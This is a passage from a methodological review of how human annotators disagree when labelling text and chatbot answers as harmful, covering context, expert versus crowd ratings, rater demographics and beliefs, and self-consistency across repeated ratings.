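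Context seemed to help more with replies than with the comments that started a discussion. Annotators agreed less about replies in both rounds, even though replies were longer on average (177 characters against 147). Ljubešić and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a reply depends more on what others have already written.

Seeing the thread also changed some labels, especially for violent comments. The share of "acceptable" labels was 2.5 percentage points higher without context. When the researchers paired labels for the same comment from the two rounds, 62 pairs were "violent" with context and "acceptable" without it, and 23 were the reverse. Only 52 pairs were "violent" in both rounds.

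One comment suggested that it was a good time to disinfect "the room with a bomb". The two annotators who saw it under its video, which showed the US president meeting members of Congress, called it violent, while the two who saw it alone called it acceptable. Context reversed the label, but an agreement coefficient would show no benefit from it because each pair agreed perfectly.

Ljubešić and colleagues think most of these reversals depended more on the video and the whole discussion than on the comments just before. If so, showing annotators only the previous comment may not help much. Showing them a longer conversation does not guarantee high agreement either, since the ToxiREX annotators saw one and still agreed only moderately.

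### Experts against crowds

An expert on harm could be an activist, a psychiatrist or an employee who writes safety policies. Studies often find that experts and ordinary raters differ in strictness, but which group is stricter varies from study to study.

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem (now Zeerak Talat) compared tweet labels from crowdworkers with those from feminist activists, who served as experts. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, possibly because experts distinguish more sharply between hateful and merely offensive posts.

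In DICES, by contrast, the in-house expert labelled more conversations "unsafe" than the crowd did. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the expert's label was "unsafe" in 30%, and only the crowd's was in 4%. If the expert labelled between 40% and 60% of the conversations "unsafe", kappa between the two sets of labels would be between about 0.21 and 0.36.

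Some of this gap comes from using a majority vote. If 45% of raters call a conversation unsafe, the crowd's label is still "safe", although a safety team might reasonably worry about it. A lower threshold, such as a third of the raters, would have brought the crowd's total closer to the experts', but it would also have flagged some conversations that the experts considered safe.

The comparison does not show whether the experts or the crowd were right. The experts write the company's guidelines for raters and oversee its safety evaluations, so their labels are a good guide to its policy. The crowd's votes are better evidence of what a varied group of Americans finds unsafe.

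It also gives little evidence of how well experts agree with each other. One expert chose each label and a pool of five then verified it, but people who check an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Among experts who worked independently, those who labelled offensive German statements agreed well, but the ToxiREX experts did not.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

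*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how experts disagree about chatbot safety. Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, without knowing which model had written each one. Agreement on boundaries was worse than chance.

The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. In one message, a user with a drinking problem mentions only that his after-work routine has become more "elaborate". In another, the user says outright that he is drinking far more than before and that his hangovers are affecting his work.

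The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together, discussing the scales and practising on other answers. They then worked alone, using a written description of every score to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about harm and six about quality. In the table, ICC is the single-rater intraclass correlation, and the last three columns give each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
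|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
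| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The pooled ICC of 0.269 means only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences in what the psychiatrists were scoring. It probably overstates their agreement, since it is higher than the ICC for six of the eight factors. Pooling can raise the figure when all the raters score one factor higher than another, such as relevance above boundaries, even if they disagree about individual answers.

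Agreement was lower on the likelihood of harm (0.161) and its severity (0.186). Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises these values to 0.37 and 0.41. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require about 21 psychiatrists for likelihood and 18 for severity.

However, the narrow range of scores probably lowered these correlations, much as skewed labels lower kappa. The average harm scores were all between 3.94 and 4.78 out of 5, so most answers must have scored near the top of the scale. The psychiatrists might have agreed much better on a set with more dangerous answers.

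Disagreement was highest on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, where scores differed from the answer's average by 0.602 points. The figure was 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and lowest, at 0.461, for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Suicide and self-harm are the most contested subjects according to the paper's text, but hallucinations rank first in its table. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so it could be very small.

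### What the psychiatrists said

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally scored it well if it couldn't. Rater B cared more about whether the user would go on to seek help, and could fail a safe answer for being so cold that the user closed the chat. Rater C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances.

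The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

This difference in strictness is enough to explain the negative alpha. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They disagree on every answer, whereas two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time, so alpha is close to −1. Alpha is this low even though neither rater distinguished between the answers, so a negative alpha isn't enough to establish the paper's explanation that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low.

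The researchers doubt that better instructions would have solved the problem. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and further discussion might only have made them conform. Settling each dispute would also have meant assuming that one answer was correct, but the psychiatrists had different, defensible ideas of good care. Rater B said that no blood test could show whether a response was good.

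They have a point, but the scoring guide probably caused some of the disagreement about boundaries. It gives a 2 to answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, when needed, a recommendation of professional care. Neither description fits an answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI. A and C seem to have resolved this in opposite ways.

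Separate yes/no questions about the disclaimer and the referral might have removed much of that disagreement. Whoever wrote the rule would still have to decide whether a chatbot must always identify itself as an AI, but only once.

The right answer can also depend on the user's age, support from other people and access to care. The psychiatrists could not see these details, and a better scoring guide could not supply them. In the interviews, Rater B described having to imagine the person receiving the answer, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do."

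The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how common any of these views is among psychiatrists. The researchers also analysed the interviews to explain the patterns in the scores, so they may have found more coherent philosophies than the psychiatrists had in mind while rating. Poor agreement is not unusual in psychiatric diagnosis either. The paper cites field trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which kappa for clinicians' diagnoses of patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78.

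### Which end of the harm scale is bad?

The paper is inconsistent about what the harm scores mean. In its scoring guide, 1 is the worst score on every factor and 5 is the best. For severity, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. For likelihood, 1 means the user is almost certain to act on harmful content, and 5 means the answer has no harmful content or clearly discourages acting on it.

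In discussing Rater C, the paper assumes the opposite, that higher harm scores mean more danger. It concludes from C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 that C saw the answers as more harmful than the other raters did. It presents this, along with C's low scores for empathy and boundaries, as part of a consistently strict outlook.

The scoring guide is almost certainly the more reliable source on which end of the scale is bad, because the psychiatrists saw its descriptions next to each answer. It also fits Rater A's account of giving high scores to answers that avoided harm. On this reading, Rater C considered the answers safer than the other two raters did, but thought they lacked empathy and proper disclaimers. That view is coherent, but it differs from the paper's description. The ICCs and alphas are the same either way.

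### Clinicians at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot answers to difficult messages about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

These percentages are raw agreement on a choice between two labels, so they are not directly comparable with the psychiatrists' correlations, which look much lower. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if clinicians called half the answers undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable. OpenAI did not publish the share of answers called undesirable alongside the agreement figures, or the number of clinicians who judged each answer.

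Raters who disagree this much can still provide a useful comparison of two models. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. If each clinician rated answers from both models, a strict clinician would have marked both down, and much of the difference in strictness would cancel out. One clinician's judgment of a single answer would still not reliably predict a colleague's.

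## How much does disagreement depend on who the annotators are?

How often annotators call something harmful depends on who they are, but their age, gender, race and country explain only a small part of their disagreement. When people from 21 countries rated offensive comments, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Annotators' beliefs can matter more than their identity, at least when the text is about the same subject as the belief.

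### Agreement within groups and between them

If identity caused most disagreement, people from the same group would agree with each other much more than with outsiders. In GRASP, Prabhakaran and colleagues test this with three measures:

- **Agreement within a group** is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from that group's ratings alone.
- **Agreement between groups** is a version of alpha that compares each member of a group only with people outside it.
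- **The group association index** is agreement within the group divided by agreement with outsiders.

An index of 1 means members of a group agree with each other as much as with outsiders. A higher index suggests that members share a view that outsiders do not. An index below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so group membership is a poor predictor of their views.

For white men in DICES-350, alpha was 0.218 within the group and 0.173 with outsiders. The index is the first alpha divided by the second, or about 1.26. It is high because both alphas are low, although the gap between them is only 0.045. If they had been 0.818 and 0.773, the same gap would have given an index of 1.06.

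There were only nine white men, so the result could be luck. To check, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They leave everyone's ratings unchanged but shuffle the demographic profiles, so that nine random raters are labeled "white man", and then recalculate the index. They repeat this many times and count how often a random group gets a more extreme index than the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, they call the result significant. Many standard tests would be misleading because they treat ratings as independent, whereas each rater judged all 350 conversations.

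They also report which results remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested, since a few groups out of many will look unusual by chance.

### Race and gender in DICES

In DICES-350, the index was not significant for any age group or gender alone. It was between 0.97 and 1.05 for the three age groups, 1.07 for men and 0.92 for women. Among the racial and ethnic groups, only Latino raters had a significant index (1.14), and it was no longer significant after the correction. Combinations of race and gender had larger effects.

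| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Alpha with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

All five indices passed the permutation test, but only the one for white men remained significant after the correction. Including Latino raters as a whole, six of the 20 groups passed. The test compares each real value only with random groups on the same side, so about two groups would have passed by chance. Some of these associations are therefore probably real, but the evidence for any single group other than white men is weak.

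White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while the whole pool chose it a little under twice as often. Asian women had no comparable shared view and agreed less with each other than with everyone else, so nine Asian women in a rater pool do not represent a single perspective.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined DICES-350 with the larger DICES-990, giving 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They fitted a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter and some conversations more harmful than others. Race and gender had strong effects in combination but weak effects separately. The estimated odds of an "unsafe" rating were 53.5% lower for East Asian women than for white men, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to choose a rating other than "safe". The paper also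 reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about its direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. That is plausible, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in about 2% of conversations, or seven of the 350.

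Over the whole dataset, demographics added little once the model accounted for individual raters. A model with only a term for each rater and each conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and letting the effect of race depend on the other traits raised it no further. The traits and the phase explained 28.1% by themselves, but much of that may come from the phase, since it had the largest effect and each phase used different conversations.

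### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The D3 dataset allows a similar test across eight world regions. Its raters, who all said they were fluent in English, scored the offensiveness of English comments from Jigsaw's datasets on a five-point scale. The researchers wanted comments that divide people, so they took half from those on which Jigsaw's annotators had tended to disagree and another 40% from those that mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

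Agreement was very low. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as "offensive" and found an alpha of 0.110 among women, 0.105 among men and about 0.108 between the two groups. Alpha for the whole pool should therefore be about 0.11.

Region mattered more here than race alone did in DICES. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. It was close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere and for the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries). Age mattered too, with an index of 1.07 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50. The highest index, 2.23, was for people over 50 in the Sinosphere, but the 104 people in that group together gave less than one rating per comment on average, so few pairs of them judged the same comment.

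These effects are statistically clear but small. Even among annotators from sub-Saharan Africa, alpha was only 0.142, compared with 0.104 between them and annotators from elsewhere. A pool drawn entirely from one region would have disagreed almost as much as the global one.

The average scores show the same pattern. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere to 1.19 in Arab countries. This 0.39-point gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations, but it is statistically significant because the study has about 150,000 ratings. Half the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive", which narrowed the regional differences slightly.

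The variance figures at the start of this section come from the same analysis. Differences between individuals were about 11 times as large as differences between countries and regions combined. Individuals differed partly in strictness, like the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers. Moral values explained a little of the variation between individuals. On a values questionnaire, raters who scored one point above their country's average on "care" (avoiding harm to others) gave offensiveness scores 0.14 points higher. The country's average on care had no significant effect.

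In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) also sorted the raters into six clusters by their answers to that questionnaire. The index ranged from 0.75 to 1.46 across the clusters, compared with 1.00 to 1.36 across regions. One cluster was more cohesive than any region, while raters in another agreed more with outsiders than with each other.

They also compared the majority votes of the eight regions on each comment. The regions differed most on comments that mention social groups, where the standard deviation between regions averaged 0.47, compared with 0.41 for randomly chosen comments. But a region could have as few as three raters per comment, so its majority vote could easily be due to chance. If the eight regional votes were coin tosses, their standard deviation would average about 0.46. A split between regions on a single comment is therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference.

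### Identity and experience in the United States

The largest American study of rater identity is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 17,280 people through Amazon's crowdwork site, and five people rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When choosing the comments, the researchers favoured ones likely to divide people.

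They then estimated how each trait changes the odds of calling a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
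|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.483 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.126 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.780 | 25% |

Gender had no significant effect, and neither did being conservative rather than liberal. The figures for experience may be skewed because people answered those questions after rating the comments, which may have reminded them of past abuse or changed what they counted as abuse.

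These ratios measure strictness. They do not show whether LGBTQ+ raters object to different comments or to the same comments at a lower threshold.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared how three pools of American raters judged the same 25,500 comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the two identities.

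The differences between the annotator pools were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool flagged 30% of comments, the control pool would flag about 29%. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings. The widest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label a comment as an insult.

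Identifying as LGBTQ raised the odds of a "toxic" rating by 64% in Kumar and colleagues' study but by less than 5% in Goyal and colleagues'. The studies used different comments, and Goyal and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 35. Kumar and colleagues wanted people's own views, while Goyal and colleagues gave raters a definition and a 50-question screening test that explained each mistake. This training may have removed part of the group difference they were looking for, much as full guidelines reduced disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

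Pools whose totals differ only slightly can still disagree about individual comments. The average toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on the four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools differed that much for 12.5%. The gaps went in both directions. Of the comments with a gap this wide, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of comments with no gap.

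Goyal and colleagues see this as support for asking people to rate comments about their own group. It is some support, but two panels from the same pool would also differ sometimes. If ratings of a typical comment had a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two random panels of five would be at least a point apart on about 11% of comments. Comments about identity may also be harder to judge, which would make any two panels differ on them more often. A second control pool would have settled whether the panels in this study differed more than two panels from the same pool would.

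### Beliefs about race and speech

A rater's beliefs can predict how they judge racist posts better than their race does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans each rated the same 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. Participants also answered questions about their politics and values, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

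Participants with higher racist-beliefs scores tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.513, which accounts for about 26% of the variation between people. Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. This standardised difference of 0.301 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

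Part of the correlation may be strong because the racist-beliefs scale and the post ratings measure much the same thing. For example, someone who denies that racial inequality exists gets a high score on the scale and will probably see nothing wrong with the post "I don't get government benefits just for being white". The researchers also averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which reduces noise and makes correlations stronger.

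Beliefs predicted ratings much less well on other material. For posts in African American English, the racist-beliefs score had a correlation of 0.089 with ratings of racism, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. For swearing, the best predictor was belief in traditional values, with a correlation of 0.252.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and conservatives again rated African American English as more racist. The link between politics and ratings of the dialect is weaker than the link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, but it could matter more in practice because it would lead a filter to block harmless posts by Black users.

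### One hundred people and 150 prompts

*PluriHarms* (January 2026) measures how the text and the rater each affect the same ratings. Li, Mire and colleagues began with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless (level 0) to clearly harmful (level 1). From these 62,612 versions they selected 150 prompts on varied subjects, 64% of them at levels 0.4 to 0.6.

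A hundred people in the United States then rated every prompt from 0 to 100, for 15,000 ratings. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100. Participants also reported their demographics and answered questions about their values, moral views, empathy and knowledge of AI.

Li and colleagues fitted separate models to see how much of the variation in ratings (R²) different information could explain.

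| Information in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 0.273 |
| Traits of the rater | 0.0232 |
| Traits of the rater and their combinations | 0.0686 |

The features of each prompt included its intended harm level, the harmful actions it might lead to and the values at stake. Signs of child abuse, self-harm or crime raised the ratings most. Raters gave higher ratings if they had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

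Li and colleagues reasonably attribute the small R² for rater traits partly to the study's design, since most of the variation was between prompts. Everyone rated the same 150 prompts, so a model with only rater traits can explain only differences between raters' average scores.

But with only 100 people, even the small effects may be partly chance. If differences in people's average scores make up a fifth of all the variation, an ordinary regression on 13 meaningless traits would be expected to reach an R² of about 0.026, slightly more than the 13 real ones did. For the 24 traits and combinations in the larger model, the expected R² would be about 0.048. Li and colleagues used a method that drops weak predictors, which should reduce this problem, but they also chose the combinations from a longer list, which makes chance correlations more likely.

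The PluriHarms results for individual traits also conflict with earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues found that people with advanced degrees flagged more comments, that religion had the largest effect and that gender had none. In PluriHarms, more educated annotators gave lower ratings, gender was a significant predictor and the importance of religion was not. Experience of online abuse was the only trait that raised ratings in both studies.

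Traits also had only small effects on which prompts a person found harmful. For example, political affiliation slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

Disagreement was highest at middle to high harm levels, between 0.4 and 0.8. One prompt that divided people asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because people's ratings can't differ much when the average is close to either end of it.

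### Group averages and individual labels

Some researchers argue from this evidence that groups see harm differently, so rater pools must represent them. Others point out that demographics poorly predict how any one person will label a text.

The best evidence for the second view comes from Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual thinks like the average member of their group. Using 5,002 annotators from Kumar and colleagues' data, they trained a model to predict each person's labels from an average of about 22 of their ratings. They then added a component for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained the same model with people assigned to groups at random.

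Grouping annotators by their real traits worked no better than grouping them at random. For women, the accuracy score (F1, where 100 is perfect) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. No difference was significant for any trait.

Identity may still matter. The model had already learned from each person's own ratings, which would reflect any effect of their identity. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still help to predict the labels of someone who has not yet rated anything. They also tested one trait at a time, although the strongest effects in DICES came from combinations of traits, and they used comments on all subjects, not just those about the groups concerned.

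In their own analysis, Kumar and colleagues also found information about individuals more useful than information about demographic groups. They adjusted the threshold of Jigsaw's toxicity filter to match people's ratings. Accuracy improved by 22% when they set the threshold separately for each demographic group and by 86% when they set it for each person. Each person had rated only about 20 comments, so some of the 86% gain may come from fitting the threshold to noise.

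Both views can be right because they concern different quantities. Suppose 47% of one group and 53% of another would call a comment toxic. If a large panel from each group voted on it, the majority labels would usually differ. But someone who guessed each person's answer from their group would be right only 53% of the time.

Evidence from D3, Kumar and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues supports the view that the choice of raters can change how much content is labeled harmful, and which borderline items are. A company that tests a chatbot only on people from one country will get a somewhat biased estimate of how many users elsewhere would object. The evidence is stronger for region, religion and past abuse than for any combination of race and gender; no such combined group in DICES-350 had more than 16 members.

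The variance figures, PluriHarms and the work of Orlikowski and colleagues support the view that individuals differ within groups, so one or two members cannot represent a group and a more uniform pool would not remove most disagreement. In DICES, alpha was about as low within each racial group as in the whole pool. The remaining disagreement comes partly from personal values, strictness and inconsistency, since the same person may rate the same text differently on another day.

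## Does the same annotator give the same answer twice?

When crowdworkers relabelled hateful or offensive posts after at least two weeks, they gave the same answer only about three-quarters of the time. They agreed with each other almost as often, so much of the disagreement about harm may come from annotators changing their answers rather than from lasting differences in values.

### Why self-agreement matters

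Self-agreement, also called intra-annotator agreement, is how often a person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Unless researchers measure it, they cannot tell whether two people disagree because they hold different views or because they label inconsistently.

Suppose two raters agree completely about what is harmful, but each answers a random tenth of yes/no items by tossing a coin. Both give a considered answer on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items, and those answers always match. On the other 19%, at least one is guessing, so they match half the time. Raw agreement is therefore 81% + 9.5% = 90.5%.

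If half the items are harmful, kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are harmful, the coin tosses raise the share of "harmful" labels to 9.5%, chance agreement is 82.8%, and kappa is 0.45. Someone who saw only 0.45 might conclude that the raters have different values. Having them label the items again would correct that mistake, because each would match their own earlier answers 90.5% of the time, as often as they match each other. If their views differed, they would match themselves more often than each other.

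Most datasets have only one label per person per item, so they can't show whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) acknowledges that, without repeated labels, its analysis can't separate a person's inconsistency from the other variation its model can't explain. The same is true of the unexplained variation in the DICES ratings.

### Hate speech, two weeks later

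Researchers rarely measure self-agreement. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research in 2022 and found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported it. More than half of these were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language. In most of the 56, annotators repeated items within a single session, so they might have remembered their earlier answers.

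Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, left a longer gap of two to eight weeks between rounds. In each round, native German speakers who were fluent in English labelled the same 96 texts, half in English and half in German, as hateful or not. The results cover the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

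These annotators repeated their own labels on 74.5% of texts (kappa 0.49) and agreed with each other on 64.2% (Fleiss' kappa 0.28). Self-agreement did not seem to fall further when more than two weeks passed between labels, but there were few data points.

Individual annotators' self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Answering by coin toss would give about 50%, so the annotator at 20.0% probably changed their threshold drastically or mixed up the answer options. Without that annotator, the average would be about 77%.

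Self-agreement was 76.9% when a text came back in the other language and 72.3% when it came back in the same one. The researchers had expected a change of language to lower consistency, because swearwords tend to feel weaker in a second language. The result does not show that switching languages makes people more consistent, since the two conditions used different texts and 8 of the 22 people were more consistent when the language stayed the same.

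In the 2025 paper, Abercrombie and colleagues repeated the test with 16 American crowdworkers, who did four tasks twice, two weeks apart. Two of the tasks were to spot offensive language and to label the sentiment of a text. The other two, which researchers usually consider more objective, were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a phrase refers to something (anaphora).

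| Task | Agreement between people | Self-agreement | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (2023) | 64.2% | 74.5% | 71% |
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |

The last column shows how often people contradicted themselves as a percentage of how often they contradicted each other. This percentage would be 100% if people had no lasting differences and only wavered. For hate speech, people contradicted themselves on 25.5% of texts and each other on 35.8%, so wavering alone could produce about 71% of the disagreement between people.

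Harm labels were less stable than anaphora labels but slightly more stable than entailment labels, so labels for the supposedly objective tasks were not consistently more stable. Lasting differences between annotators also seem to have mattered more for entailment than for offensive language, which one would not expect if disagreement about offence were mainly about values.

These figures probably overstate instability in a typical dataset. For each of the four tasks, the researchers chose 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and people tend to change their own answers on the same items they disagree about with others. In the hate speech study, texts with higher agreement between people also tended to have higher self-agreement, with a correlation of 0.62. For offensive language, kappa was only 0.27 for self-agreement and 0.05 for agreement between people.

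Trained annotators may also be more consistent. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite a project in which closely supervised experts labelled abusive language with a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports average consistency of between 86% and 91% in a team of five, although for similar rather than identical posts.

Larger panels reduce this inconsistency. The majority vote of the 22 raters was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of the hate speech texts (kappa 0.77), so the panel was more consistent than most of its members.

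Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when annotators disagree with each other but not with their own earlier answers, the likely cause is their values, and that ambiguity or carelessness is more likely when they disagree with both. To test this, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa was 0.26 for the offensive language items), and their final labels did not predict how well annotators agreed with each other or with themselves.

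### Similar prompts, different scores

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings used to train chatbots do not express a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". Other people have relevant values but form a judgment on the spot, so their answers depend on the wording or on what they happen to notice.

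The researchers looked for this in chatbot data, using the 0-to-100 harm ratings in PluriHarms and an older dataset, PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers by how much they liked them. They found similar prompts rated by the same person using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so a computer can compare meanings. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

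Neither percentage measures self-agreement well. The model compared prompts, but PRISM users were scoring answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one answer was better. Only 44 of the 65 matching pairs also came from the same chatbot.

The PRISM percentage is also uncertain. In a check in the paper's appendix, which used the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool of pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points, which would be very hard to reach if only a fifth of pairs differed by 15 points or more.

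Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats by their likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as judgments formed on the spot, 4 as errors such as not reading the answer, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. In the most striking case, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Such cases show that people can be very inconsistent, but not how often, because the researchers examined only repeats with large differences and do not report how many other repeats got similar scores. The cases also provide little evidence about harm, since 18 of the 44 were greetings or other small talk and only 4 involved ethical or political questions.

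### Seven pairs of prompts

The evidence about harm comes from PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the prompt pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and judged one prompt to be more harmful in each of the other four, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat.

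The 35.7% therefore includes differences that the researchers expected. By the definitions in the appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings, someone scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have. Without those, the share falls to about 20%.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases, or 16.7%.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
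|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs questions are harmless, and almost everyone rated them that way. For the other two pairs together, the share is 23%.

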